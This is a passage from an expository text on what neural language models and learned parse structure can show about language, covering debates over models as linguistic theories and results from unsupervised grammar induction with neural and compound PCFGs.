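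An experiment in the style of Wiegreffe and Pinter could at least show whether the network's performance depends on giving the object more weight. A researcher would retrain the grammar several times each with the weight in verb phrases fixed on the verb, fixed on the object, and split equally, then compare the perplexities with those of the original. If they were all about the same, the heavier weight on objects would be incidental. If fixing the weight on the verb clearly raised perplexity, the next step would be to repeat the experiment on a language like Japanese, where the verb comes after its object, to see whether the weight goes to the object or just to whatever comes last in a verb phrase.

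## Deciding what the model stands for

Suppose the experiments on verb phrases showed clearly that the network Kuncoro and colleagues trained depends on giving objects most of the weight. That would be a fact about one network. To use it as evidence about anything else, a researcher has to name the network's target, the thing it is a model of. The target could be the newspaper text in the treebank, the English that its speakers share, what a learner could pick up from text, or the mind of someone who speaks English. The same weights might be good evidence about the newspaper text and almost no evidence about the mind.

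A model's target depends on how the researcher interprets the model, since nothing inside the model determines it. Grindrod (2024), in *Modelling Language using Large Language Models*, borrows an example from the philosopher Michael Weisberg. A pair of equations began as a model of predators and prey in the Adriatic after the First World War, and Goodwin later used them to model the relation between employment and the workers' share of national income. Weisberg calls the researcher's interpretation a construal. The researcher pairs parts of the model with parts of the target, decides which features of the target the model should capture, and sets two standards of accuracy, one for the model's output and one for whether the model produces that output in the same way as the target does.

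A researcher who offers learned structure as evidence is claiming that something inside the model corresponds to something outside it. The researcher therefore has to meet the second standard and pair the hidden states with something, which someone who only wants to predict text doesn't need to do.

### The network as a theory

The boldest option is to treat the network itself as a theory of language. *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing* (Baroni, 2022) proposes this at two levels. An untrained architecture is a general theory that defines a space of possible grammars. Once trained on English, the network is a grammar of English, because it predicts which sentences a speaker would accept.

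An untrained architecture can be a theory only if it favours some grammars over others. As evidence that architectures do this, Baroni cites an experiment in which Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained four kinds of network on four examples, each pairing a string of letters with a single letter. The rules "copy the middle letter" and "copy the third letter" both fit all four examples.

| Input | Middle letter | Third letter |
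|---|---|---|
| aabaa | b | b |
| bbabb | a | a |
| aaaaa | a | a |
| bbbbb | b | b |
| aaabaaa (new) | b | a |

On new strings like the last one, transformers (the design behind today's large language models) and recurrent networks with attention strongly preferred the middle letter. Convolutional networks and recurrent networks without attention strongly preferred the third. The training data were the same, so the preferences came from the designs. Baroni concludes that networks are not blank slates, and that researchers should stop presenting the networks' successes as evidence of what a blank slate can learn.

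Piantadosi (2024), in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, goes further, claiming that language models "implement genuine theories of language" and have overtaken the generative tradition that Chomsky founded. As Grindrod reports the argument, the models are precise, make good predictions and fit well with neuroscience and psychology. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* also discusses Ambridge and Blything, who add that language models are better than linguists' theories at predicting which verbs people accept in which sentence patterns. If language is like a financial market or an insect colony, where behaviour emerges from a vast number of interactions, any accurate theory of it may be too complicated to understand intuitively. In that case, it would be a mistake to demand a short, readable theory.

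One objection to treating a language model as a theory is that a file of billions of numbers doesn't state anything. Grindrod admits that calling it a theory looks at first like a category error, since language models predict the next word and linguists aren't trying to explain which word comes next. But a network may predict well because it tracks the features linguists do want to explain. If so, someone could extract predictions and perhaps explanations from it. This reply seems right, but it makes the extracted account the theory and the weights only its source. Baroni leaves this possibility open, noting that an earlier generation of networks inspired Optimality Theory, which linguists write in symbols.

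Treating the code that defines an architecture as a theory of language has a different problem, because few people seem committed to it. Baroni counted the relevant papers at a workshop on analysing neural networks. In 2018, 12 of 13 studied one type of recurrent network. In 2020, all nine studied transformers, and none gave a reason for the choice, although the two designs process a sentence very differently. Researchers had switched to whatever worked best in applications, which suggests that they had not seriously proposed the recurrent network as a theory of language.

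If we treat a network as a theory of English, then the structure it learns, such as its head-like weights, is part of what the theory proposes and so is not evidence that the theory is true. That evidence would have to come from the network's predictions about speakers. Baroni complains that researchers mostly check whether networks capture patterns that linguists have already described, when a good theory should also predict new ones.

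### The case against learning about speakers

Chomsky holds that linguistics is about the system in a speaker's mind that makes language possible, which he calls an I-language (for "internal"). Languages in the everyday sense, such as English or Dutch, are E-languages ("external"), and in 1986 Chomsky dismissed them as "mere artifacts" with no role in explanation. If a model is meant to represent the I-language, several things count against neural networks.

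The best-known difference between language models and people is how much data they learn from. Kodner, Payne and Heinz, in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, a reply to Piantadosi, point out that people learn language from several orders of magnitude less data. They call children's ability to become fluent after so little exposure "the central mystery of language learning". A model that needs vastly more text doesn't explain that ability, however well it writes.

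A second objection concerns languages that people supposedly cannot learn. If innate constraints limit which languages a child can acquire, a good model of the child should have the same limits. Chomsky and others expect a network could learn such "impossible" languages just as well as real ones, in which case it couldn't explain why human languages are the way they are.

The philosopher Gabe Dupre adds that text records performance (what people say and write), but the thing to explain is competence (the knowledge behind it). "You're going where?" and "Had lunch at Franky's earlier" are ordinary sentences, but a grammar of English that covered them would be so much more complicated that some syntacticians treat them as learned exceptions. Training a network to predict text doesn't separate these exceptions from other sentences. Conversely, a grammar may allow any number of "very"s in a row,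 which no corpus could show.

*Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* reports a further objection from Kodner and colleagues, that prediction is not explanation. They compare language models with Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions accurately by adding more and more circles. Enough circles can reproduce almost any path, so its accuracy revealed little about why the planets move as they do. Neural networks can likewise approximate almost any function. In *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, Katzir rejects Piantadosi's claim outright.

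The comparison with Ptolemy's circles is a weaker objection than it looks, because what a network learns from the data it gets is more relevant than what it could approximate with unlimited data. The four-letter-string experiment shows that designs differ a great deal in what they learn, so the success of a particular design is informative.

The evidence on impossible languages is mixed. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, describe experiments that they ran with Kallini and other colleagues, training small language models on English and on distorted versions of it. One version shuffled the words by a fixed rule, and another added a marker exactly four tokens away from each verb. The models learned English faster than any of the distorted versions, but Chomsky's claim was about whether such languages can be learned at all.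 The human evidence is also uncertain. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, their reply to commentators, Futrell and Mahowald note that people in one experiment learned an "impossible" variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian.

As for competence, Fox and Katzir have argued that people who make agreement mistakes still have error-free knowledge underneath, whereas a network has only its error-prone output. Futrell and Mahowald reply that we can draw the same distinction inside a network, for example between the information in its vectors and what its last step extracts. They add that linguists infer human competence from performance too, since even judging whether a sentence is grammatical is a performance. This is a fair reply, but it makes a network's competence a claim about its hidden states, which needs its own evidence.

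These objections apply to one choice of target, and none of them rules out using a network to learn about a corpus or a public language.

### A public language, or what is possible in one

Grindrod accepts much of the case against networks as theories of the mind and instead treats them as models of the language a community shares. Many philosophers think of a public language as a set of conventions, which belong to a group and exist only if people follow them. A huge record of what many people have written is therefore a sensible place to look for them. The objection that networks learn from more language than a child hears no longer applies, because someone describing a public language, such as a lexicographer, can properly use more data than that.

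Chomsky objected to E-languages partly because they have no clear boundaries. Some dialects of German, for example, are close to Dutch and unintelligible to speakers of other German dialects. Grindrod answers that economists can study wages in the north of England even though someone has to decide, somewhat arbitrarily, where the north begins.

A more worrying objection is that language models only model their training text. The computer scientist Csaba Veres therefore proposes calling them "corpus models". Grindrod replies that a perfect model of the training text would have memorized it, and that developers work to prevent memorization. They regularly test the model during training on text they have held back, and treat worsening scores as a sign that it is memorizing. A model that predicts unseen text must have picked up patterns that hold beyond its training text.

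This answers the charge of memorization, but it doesn't show that the network models a public language. Developers usually take the held-out text from the same sources as the training text. A network trained on nine-tenths of a newspaper may predict the last tenth well and still do badly on conversations in Glasgow. Grindrod's argument requires the training text to be representative. In *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, Ladyman and Nefdt say that a network is a good model of people's wider linguistic output to the extent that it predicts text from outside its corpus. Researchers can measure how well it does this.

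Grindrod also suggests how to decide which parts of a network belong in the construal. If only networks with a certain feature capture a syntactic relation, the feature probably matters. If networks without it do just as well, seemingly by the same procedure, it can be left out. The attention weights in the neural grammar do badly on this test, since adding them to the stack-only version barely changed its perplexity. The older composition function might also have favoured heads, but less visibly, in which case both versions would be using the same procedure.

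Ladyman and Nefdt prefer a more abstract target, the modal structure of a language, which is what could or would happen under various conditions, whatever mechanism is responsible. They compare this to Kepler's model of the solar system, which includes no forces but implies that Venus must show a full set of phases like the Moon's, because Venus orbits inside the Earth's path. Likewise, a network that predicts "are" after "the keys to the cabinet" and "is" after "the key to the cabinet" has captured a dependence in English, even if speakers manage agreement quite differently. They cite an experiment by Linzen and colleagues, who trained a network to predict whether a verb would be singular or plural. It was right 99% of the time overall, and 82% of the time with as many as four misleading nouns between the subject and the verb.

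They place language models somewhere between Ptolemy and Kepler, but their general claim is very hard to refute. They say a corpus must have modal structure because otherwise nobody could predict it, and they grant that even Earth-centred astronomy captured some such structure. By that standard, every decent language model does too. A claim about a particular dependence, such as the one between a verb and its subject, is easier to refute.

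### What a learner could do

Researchers sometimes ask whether anything could learn a certain pattern without help. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* treats this as a search for how-possibly explanations, which show one way something could happen without claiming that it happens that way.

The paper's main example is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Schelling put two kinds of counter on a grid and moved them according to a mild preference, such as for at least a third of a counter's neighbours to be of its own kind. The counters still ended up segregated. No real city works like this, and Schelling made no effort to show that one does. But many people had believed that segregation must come from strong prejudice or systematic discrimination, and the model gave them a reason to doubt that it must, though not to think that real cities are free of prejudice.

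The argument from the poverty of the stimulus contains a "must" of the same kind. Put exactly, the claim is that no learner without an innate constraint $B$ can acquire a pattern $P$ from data $D$. One counterexample would refute this, so a researcher needs a learner that

1. does not have $B$ built in,
2. receives nothing richer than $D$, and
3. acquires $P$.

The design of the learner settles the first point, and the training data settle the second. To settle the third, the researcher tests the learner on new sentences, which doesn't require knowing what its hidden states contain. Linguists study children the same way, since their evidence that a child has acquired a rule is what the child says and understands.

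A better behavioural test is often enough to tell whether a learner has relied on a shortcut, without examining its inner structure. Futrell and Mahowald describe an experiment in which Ahuja and colleagues trained networks on English-like text where every subject stood right beside its verb. The text could include "I saw the key to the cabinets" but never "The key to the cabinets is on the table". The networks could therefore have learned either that a verb agrees with its subject or that it agrees with the noun just before it. When tested on sentences that separated subject and verb, they preferred agreement with the subject, which ruled out the shortcut.

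The structure a network learns matters to this argument when no practical test separates the shortcut from the rule, or when $P$ is itself a representation. For example, if the claim is that children acquire parse trees, and not just the behaviour that parse trees would predict, then correct behaviour from a network does not show whether it acquired $P$.

A model's success can refute a claim that something can't be learned, but its failure doesn't prove the claim, because another learner might succeed. In 2018 McCoy and colleagues found that recurrent networks trained to turn statements into questions learned a rule based on word order. Futrell and Mahowald report that Ahuja and colleagues later got a rule based on sentence structure from the same data by changing the training objective.

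Results on harder constructions conflict. According to *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, Ziv and colleagues found that many language models do poorly on constructions such as parasitic gaps ("Which paper did you file without reading?"). Johnsen found that models trained to follow instructions judged parasitic gaps and question formation much as a structural account predicts. One of Ziv's co-authors is Katzir, who thinks language models are poor theories of the mind, so a researcher can hold that view and still use the models to study what is learnable from text.

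### How much the amount of data matters

The objection about data quantity is strongest here because it directly challenges the second requirement. Children acquire their language from fewer than 100 million words by about age 13. GPT-3 was trained on around 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), very roughly 5,000 times as much. A pattern that GPT-3 learned might not be learnable from the amount of language a child gets.

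The BabyLM Challenge, a competition for training language models on at most 100 million words, was a response to this. On measures such as grammatical knowledge, some entries did about as well as Llama 2, which was trained on trillions of words. However, many of the best entries went through their text hundreds or thousands of times, and a thousand passes through 100 million words means processing 100 billion words in total.

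Whether the repetition matters depends on the nativist's claim. If the claim is that the input lacks the information a learner needs, repetition does not matter, because rereading a text adds no information to it. If the claim is that a child could not extract the information in the time available, a thousand passes seem to give the model an unfair advantage.

Futrell and Mahowald also reply that researchers have built linguistic structure into networks in many ways, including the neural grammars of Dyer and colleagues, and that this made learning somewhat more efficient but left the networks far behind children. They argue that there is therefore no evidence yet that built-in grammar is the main thing networks lack, and that formal linguistics has no learner of its own with comparable abilities. These are reasonable points about the burden of proof, but they don't show that a network could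 close the gap without built-in grammar.

Futrell and Mahowald argue more broadly that learning does not logically require strict limits on the grammars a child can consider. Very large networks can memorize their training data, yet they often generalize better than smaller ones. This is evidence against the older view that a learner must be limited to a small set of hypotheses or it will memorize its data and fail on anything new. Children may still have such limits, as Futrell and Mahowald acknowledge, but the belief that learning would be impossible without them is no longer a good reason to think so.

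Some linguists sympathetic to the generative tradition concede part of Piantadosi's argument. Chesi (2025), in *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?*, holds that the evidence against the poverty of the stimulus partly supports Piantadosi, and asks generative linguists to be more rigorous. Hao (2025), in *Generative linguistics, Large Language Models, and the social nature of scientific success*, replies that the crisis in generative linguistics comes from the field's limited social ambitions and has little to do with rigour.

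### From how-possibly to how-actually

A how-actually explanation identifies the mechanism that really produces a phenomenon. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* adopts two conditions for such an explanation from Cao and Yamins. First, the model must take the same kind of input as people, do the relevant task and predict a broad range of their behaviour. Second, its inner workings must map onto the brain's by the same sort of mathematical transformation that would map one person's brain onto another's. This prevents a researcher from forcing a match with an arbitrarily flexible mapping.

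Some models of vision nearly meet both conditions. A network trained to recognize objects makes errors like those of people and monkeys, and its lower, middle and upper layers best predict activity in successive areas of the visual system. Language models meet neither condition. They predict less difficulty than people have with sentences such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", and they usually learn from far more text than people encounter. They predict some brain activity during reading, but untrained networks also do so to a lesser degree, and a reanalysis attributed much of the success to simple variables such as sentence length. Neuroscientists also disagree about how the brain's language system is organized, so it is unclear what would count as a good match.

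The paper describes how-possibly and how-actually explanations as two ends of a continuum, and treats training on a child-sized amount of text as a step towards the how-actually end. That seems only half right. Such training makes a claim about learnability much stronger, because it satisfies the second requirement, but it may not make the network's mechanism any more like a child's.

### Networks that need linguistics to describe them

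Futrell and Mahowald argue against replacing linguistic theory with neural networks, because the theory is still the best description of what the models have learned. They take the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who imagined aliens able to predict human movements from physics alone. The aliens could predict that a certain clump of atoms would move towards a coffee shop, but without the concept of wanting coffee they would miss something simple and true. Dennett called such concepts "real patterns". Futrell and Mahowald consider "grammatical subject" a real pattern too. An account of agreement that listed a network's activations and never mentioned subjects might be accurate, but it would be unwieldy and would not generalize.

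Futrell and Mahowald use an imaginary result about c-command to illustrate what learned structure could show. Roughly, a word in a parse tree c-commands everything inside the phrase beside it. Suppose that for any pair of words, one number in a network's hidden states was positive exactly when the first c-commanded the second. They stress that no real result is this clean, but from this one they would conclude that the relation is useful for handling English, that a learner can acquire it with little built-in bias towards language, and that brains might represent it in a similar way. The finding would support the first two conclusions quite directly, while the third would be a hypothesis for experiments on people. Failing to find the number would show much less, because the researcher might have used the wrong method, or the network might do without a relation that people need.

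Bolhuis and colleagues, commenting on the article, call language models useless for linguistics because the models are probabilistic systems that analyse strings of words, whereas the mind builds hierarchical structures. Futrell and Mahowald answer that a system that learns from strings can still represent more than strings. People learn language from sound waves, for example, but represent more than sound. This removes an objection in principle, but doesn't establish what any given network represents.

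Another commentator, Philip Resnik, imagines aliens who learned to produce language by reading everything people have ever written, and asks why anyone would expect the mechanisms in their brains to match ours. Futrell and Mahowald argue that a hard problem with many constraints has few solutions, so different systems tend to arrive at similar ones. Resnik doubts that this holds for language, which divides into very different subproblems. He points out that sharks and dolphins both catch prey, but sharks sense electric fields and dolphins use echoes. Futrell and Mahowald reply that dolphin scientists would learn a great deal from studying sharks.

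Dolphin scientists would surely learn something from studying sharks, mostly about what catching prey requires. But if they found electric sensors in a shark and concluded that dolphins use them to hunt, they would be making the mistake Resnik has in mind. The reply is a good argument for using models to study what is possible, but a weak one for using them to study what is in a speaker's mind.

### The phrase-head claim for each target

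"Neural networks learn that phrases have heads" could mean any of the following.

| Target | Claim | What Kuncoro and colleagues' result still needs |
|---|---|---|
| The trained network | It builds most phrases around one part | Gate values and vector lengths, to show that the weights matter |
| The treebank | Something in this text and its brackets makes it useful to favour one part | Restarts, and the same network trained on a language without heads |
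| Public English | English phrases have heads by convention | Other genres and speech, and phrases that nobody bracketed beforehand |
| What is possible in English | Changing the head changes what else can occur in the sentence, more than changing another word does | Tests that swap one word at a time |
| A possible learner | A learner with no rule for heads can acquire patterns that depend on them | Training without brackets, and behaviour on new sentences |
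| A speaker's mind | Speakers represent a phrase mainly by its head | Evidence from speakers, and a reason to match the weights to something they do |

The claims differ in the kind of evidence they need, not just the amount. For the claim about a possible learner, the attention weights are nearly irrelevant. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys", the head of the subject. If a network with no built-in rule for heads learned this from plain text and got it right in new sentences, it would support the claim even if its attention weights were spread evenly over every phrase. The obstacle for Kuncoro and colleagues' network is that it learned from hand-drawn brackets, which no child gets. The usual complaint that networks train on far more text than a child hears doesn't apply, because its training text has only about a million words.

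The heavy weight on objects in verb phrases can be read as evidence about different things, depending on what the model stands for. It could be a modest discovery about what helps predict the grammar's next step in the treebank. A claim about public English would need a convention that treats the object as the centre of the phrase, but the usual signs of a head, such as carrying the inflection, point to the verb. A claim about speakers' minds would be unlikely from the start and would have no evidence from speakers behind it. Kuncoro and colleagues made roughly the treebank claim, and even that is only partly supported without restarts or a control language.

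## Giving the hypothesis a variable in the model

Kuncoro and colleagues had to argue that their attention weights marked the heads of phrases, because the definition of their network contains no heads. A researcher can avoid that argument by giving the hypothesis a latent variable. For phrase heads, this would mean a lexicalized grammar, which marks one word in every phrase as its head. The fitted model then has a posterior over the possible heads of each phrase, which researchers can interpret without knowing gate values or vector lengths.

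Such a model, however, assumes part of what it is supposed to test. A lexicalized grammar gives "the hungry cat" a head whatever text it learns from, so finding that every phrase has a head would not be evidence. Only results that could have come out differently count as evidence, such as which word has the highest posterior probability of being the head, or whether the grammar fits new text better than a similar grammar without heads.

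Kim argues that latent variables are still useful, even though networks without them have been successful, because they give direct access to structure that other networks capture only implicitly and let researchers impose constraints, such as requiring the structure to be a valid tree. Most researchers who take this approach make the whole parse tree latent and check whether the learned trees resemble the ones linguists draw.

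### Summing over the trees

The grammars in this work have a start symbol $S$, a set of nonterminals, which stand for kinds of phrase, and a set of preterminals, which stand for kinds of word. There are three types of rule:

$$S \to A \qquad A \to B\,C \qquad T \to w$$

Here $A$ is a nonterminal, $B$ and $C$ are nonterminals or preterminals, $T$ is a preterminal and $w$ is a word. Every phrase has two parts. Each rule $r$ has a probability $\pi_r$, and the probabilities of the rules that expand a given symbol add up to 1.

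The telescope sentence had only two trees, so we could add up their probabilities one by one. A long sentence has far too many trees for that, so the inside algorithm works upwards from short stretches of words. Let $\beta^A_{ij}$ be the total probability that symbol $A$ produces the words between positions $i$ and $j$. Then

$$\beta^A_{ij} = \sum_{k}\sum_{B,C} \pi_{A \to BC}\;\beta^B_{ik}\;\beta^C_{kj}$$

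where $k$ runs over the places at which the stretch can divide.

*On the goals of linguistic theory* (Portelance and Jasbi, 2024) gives the example "pancakes or bacon and eggs", which can mean a choice between pancakes and a plate of bacon and eggs, or eggs with either pancakes or bacon. Suppose a noun phrase expands into a noun and a "tail" with probability 0.8, or into a smaller noun phrase and a tail with probability 0.2. A tail is a conjunction followed by a noun (probability 0.6) or by a noun phrase (0.4). These numbers are invented, and the probabilities of the words can be left out because they are the same in the trees for both readings.

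| Stretch of words | Symbol | Inside probability |
|---|---|---|
| or bacon | tail | 0.6 |
| and eggs | tail | 0.6 |
| pancakes or bacon | noun phrase | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 |
| bacon and eggs | noun phrase | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 |
| or bacon and eggs | tail | 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.192 |
| the whole phrase | noun phrase | 0.8 × 0.192 + 0.2 × 0.48 × 0.6 = 0.2112 |

The last row adds up the contributions of the two trees. The tree that keeps bacon and eggs together contributes 0.1536 to the total, so its posterior is about 73%. The computation grows with the number of rules and the cube of the sentence's length, which is manageable for ordinary sentences even when they have billions of trees.

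### Letting a network set the rule probabilities

The obvious way to fit such a grammar is to store one number for each rule and adjust the numbers. It had a poor record from Carroll and Charniak's experiments onwards. Kim, Dyer and Rush (2019), in *Compound Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars for Grammar Induction*, kept the grammar and changed where its probabilities come from. In their neural grammar, every symbol $A$ has a vector $w_A$, every pair of possible parts has a vector $u_{BC}$ and a number $b_{BC}$, and the probability of a rule is

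$$\pi_{A \to BC} = \frac{\exp(u_{BC}^\top w_A + b_{BC})}{\sum_{B'C'} \exp(u_{B'C'}^\top w_A + b_{B'C'})}$$

A small network computes the probabilities of the other two types of rule in a similar way. Training adjusts the parameters along the gradient of the sentence's log probability. The inside algorithm consists of additions and multiplications, so software can calculate how a small change in any parameter would affect that probability. Kim and colleagues point out that this amounts to expectation-maximization with exact posteriors, except that each re-estimation is a small step.

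The network changes the search for rule probabilities. Rules with the same parts share a vector, so evidence about one rule affects the others. The grammar does not get smaller. With 30 nonterminals and 60 preterminals, it still has 30 × 90 × 90 = 243,000 two-part rules, and the pair vectors alone, at 256 numbers each, contain about two million parameters. The network also doesn't allow any new kind of grammar, since a table could store whatever probabilities it computes.

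On English, the neural version averaged an F1 of 50.8, while Kim could not get the table version above 35 despite an extensive search over its settings. The table version also fitted its own training text much worse, although it could have represented the same grammar. Training had therefore failed to find good parameters for it, and it would have been a mistake to treat decades of such failures as evidence that text contains too little information about phrases.

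### A vector for each sentence

The neural grammar is still context-free. If the verb is "watched", the object is more likely to be a film, but the grammar can't use this unless it has a special symbol for the purpose. The compound grammar adds a vector $z$ of 64 numbers, drawn afresh for each sentence from a normal distribution. The network receives $z$ along with the symbols' vectors, so every sentence has its own rule probabilities:

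$$p(x) = \int \Big(\sum_{t} p(t \mid z)\Big)\, p(z)\, dz$$

The sum covers the trees $t$ whose words are $x$. Once $z$ is fixed, the model is an ordinary context-free grammar and the inside algorithm computes the sum exactly. The integral over $z$ has no such shortcut. Kim and colleagues therefore train a second network to read the sentence and propose a distribution $q(z \mid x)$, and they maximize a lower bound on the log probability:

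$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}[\log p(x \mid z)] - \mathrm{KL}\big[q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big]$$

The first term rewards vectors that make the sentence probable. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalizes $q$ for differing from the prior, the distribution of $z$ before the sentence is observed.

The vectors seem to record mainly topic. Kim found that the nearest neighbours of a sentence about a retiring finance executive were mostly about other executives. Changing the vector while keeping the tree fixed turned phrases like "of the company's capital structure" into phrases like "above the treasury's seven-year note". Using the tree as a template and the vector to help fill it looks sensible. In this template, however, the grammar failed to group the last two words, such as "capital structure", as a phrase.

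### Better trees, much worse fit

Kim's dissertation gives these results for English, using the best of four runs for the two grammars:

| Model | Perplexity | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural grammar | 252.6 | 52.6 |
| Compound grammar | 196.3 | 60.1 |
| Ordinary recurrent language model (an LSTM) | 86.2 | no trees |

The averages over the four runs were lower, at 50.8 and 55.2. The highest possible F1 was 84.3, because the treebank has phrases with more than two parts, which these grammars cannot produce. A tree that always branches to the right scores 39.5. Training also made some use of the treebank, since Kim used F1 on a separate set of treebank sentences to choose settings such as the number of symbols.

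The compound grammar recovered 75% of the treebank's noun phrases but only 42% of its verb phrases. The evidence that a learner groups verbs with their objects is therefore much weaker than the overall score suggests.

Kim tried to close the very large gap in perplexity by letting each word depend on the words before it as well as on its preterminal and the sentence vector. The perplexity then nearly matched the language model's, but F1 fell to about 25, not far above the 19.2 that random trees score.

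To see why, write the probability of a sentence as $\sum_t p(t)\,p(x \mid t)$. Training favours a tree only insofar as it makes the words more probable. In the extreme case, the words depend entirely on earlier words, so $p(x \mid t)$ is the same for every tree with the right number of words. It then cancels out of the posterior:

$$p(t \mid x) = \frac{p(t)}{\sum_{t'} p(t')}$$

where $t'$ runs over trees of the same length. Every ten-word sentence would get the same posterior, whatever its words were. The model would still contain a variable called a parse tree, and its perplexity could be excellent, but the variable would contain no information about any particular sentence. Kim's model had not gone quite so far. A researcher can check for the problem by comparing the posteriors of different sentences of equal length, or by substituting random trees and measuring how much less probable the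 words become.

Sentence vectors can go unused in the same way, which researchers call posterior collapse. If using the vector would add 5 to the bound through its first term but subtract 7 through its second, the model would learn to ignore the vector. Kim saw this with a recurrent language model trained on questions and answers from Yahoo. Adding a sentence vector in the standard way gave a divergence of 0.01, so the vector was practically unused, and perplexity was slightly worse than without it. Randomly hiding half the preceding words from the model raised the divergence to 5.29, but also raised the perplexity from about 62 to 75.

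A more careful search for each sentence's distribution did better, with a divergence of 7.19 and a perplexity of 60.4. So the collapse was partly a failure of optimization, and weakening the rest of the model isn't always necessary. Kim adds that a high divergence does not prove that the vector is doing anything meaningful.

Designers still often weaken a component on purpose. Kemal and Lieck (2026), in *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction*, trained networks to compress each short artificial sentence into a single vector by merging neighbouring items, then to rebuild the sentence. They kept the output layer simple so that it could not compensate for badly chosen trees. Their best networks recovered the artificial grammar but reproduced their input poorly, and none of the training schedules they tried made one network good at both. They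 eventually trained a separate network on trees that the earlier networks had agreed on.

A model's fit to text can improve without its trees improving, even when the model has no flexible component. Kim cites a 2007 experiment in which Johnson and colleagues started with a grammar estimated from hand-drawn trees and continued training it on plain text. The text became more probable under the grammar, but the grammar moved far from the original. The likely reason is that English violates the grammar's independence assumptions, so the grammar may fit best when its symbols encode something other than phrases.

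### Training a stronger model on the trees

If the compound grammar's trees are useful but its context-free rules are a poor way to predict words, another model might use the trees better. Kim tested this by training recurrent neural network grammars on trees from several sources. The test of grammatical knowledge used pairs such as "the senators near the assistant are old" and the same sentence with "is". A model got a pair right if it gave the grammatical version the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

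| Source of the trees | Perplexity | Pairs correct | Pairs correct after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered Neurons, a language model with tree-like gates | 95.2 | 61.7% | 61.9% |
| Neural grammar | 95.8 | 68.1% | 69.1% |
| Compound grammar | 89.8 | 70.0% | 76.1% |
| Treebank, with phrases divided into two parts | 80.6 | 70.4% | 76.1% |

During the further training, the trees became latent again, so the network could revise them. The network that started from the compound grammar's trees reached an F1 of 66.9 and a perplexity of 83.7, better than the plain language model's 86.2. Kim suspects that the gain in F1 came partly from combining two different parsers.

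This is better evidence for the induced trees than their F1 is, because the network and its training stayed the same while the trees changed. A critic could attribute a single good score to the network, but the difference between 61.7% and 70.0% is harder to attribute to it. The plain language model got 60.9%, even though it fit the text better than the network trained on the compound grammar's trees did before its further training. The main reservation is that Kim used the treebank to pick the best run of each model.

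The compound grammar itself got only 50.7% of the agreement pairs right, which is about chance, although the trees it found help another model with agreement. With 30 kinds of phrase, it may have had too few symbols to also separate singular from plural.

### Larger grammars and a different objective

The next advance came from larger grammars. In *Simple Hardware-Efficient PCFGs with Independent Left and Right Productions*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023) assumed that a phrase's two parts are independent once the phrase's symbol is known. Each rule's probability is then the product of one number for the left part and one for the right. With 4,096 nonterminals and twice as many preterminals, the factored grammar needs about 100 million numbers, whereas a full table would need about 600 billion rule probabilities.

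At 128 nonterminals, the grammar with the extra assumption did worse than the neural grammar, with a perplexity of 231.7 against 181.1 and an F1 of 51.1 against 56.7. But the neural grammar ran out of memory at 256 nonterminals, while the simpler one could grow to 4,096, where its perplexity was 132.5 and its F1 was 65.1. That perplexity is still far from the 86.2 of Kim's language model, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge a large remaining gap to transformers. The assumption also affects what a researcher can look for. If a verb restricts which objects it can take, the rule cannot record the connection, so the symbol for the whole verb phrase has to encode it.

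Even with these results, fit is a limited guide to trees. It can distinguish a hopeless grammar from a reasonable one, but it is nearly useless for choosing among reasonable ones. In *Improving Unsupervised Constituency Parsing via Maximizing Semantic Information*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) trained eight copies of each of five kinds of grammar and checked, for each sentence, whether the copies that made it more probable also gave it a better tree. The average rank correlations were between −0.01 and 0.11. Early in training, better overall fit correlated with better overall F1, but for the neural grammar this correlation had dropped below 0.4 by the late stages.

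Chen and colleagues proposed rewarding trees for matching the units of a sentence's meaning. They had a large language model paraphrase each sentence, then looked for strings of words that appeared unchanged in the paraphrases. If "she postponed the meeting until Friday" becomes "until Friday she postponed the meeting", the unchanged strings are "until Friday" and "she postponed the meeting". A string scores highly if it appears in many paraphrases of its own sentence but in paraphrases of few other sentences. The signal is noisy, since most textbooks would not count "she postponed the meeting" as a phrase of the original sentence. Still, adding it to the training objective raised F1 by about 13 points in English and by 5 to 7 in Chinese, French and German.

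Because the paraphraser had learned from vastly more text than the treebank contains, the improved grammars no longer show what a learner could get from the treebank's sentences alone. But they did not simply copy the paraphraser's explicit knowledge of syntax, since the paraphraser got an F1 of only 36 in English when prompted to draw the trees itself.

Park and Kim (2025), in *Probability Distribution Collapse*, question whether large grammars need all their symbols. They measured how much the rule probabilities of two symbols differ, on a scale from 0 (identical) to about 0.69 (no overlap). Many pairs in the neural grammar were similar. In one example pair, which scored 0.2, the symbols shared 71% of the rules that carried most of their probability. A grammar with 30 nonterminals may therefore contain far fewer than 30 kinds of phrase.

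The redesigned network made the symbols more distinct, and a grammar with 90 nonterminals reached an F1 of 70.2. Most of the improvement came from guidance by trees from three earlier unsupervised parsers. With 30 nonterminals and the same guidance, the old neural grammar got 68.3 and the new one got 69.4. Without guidance, the new one got only 46.2, so distinct symbols did not by themselves produce better trees.

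The most recent step is to replace the network that scores the rules. Yamaki, Mochihashi and colleagues (2026), in *Holographic Neural PCFG for Unsupervised Parsing*, combine the vectors of a phrase and one of its parts by circular correlation:

$$[a \star b]_k = \sum_{i=0}^{d-1} a_i\, b_{(k+i) \bmod d}$$

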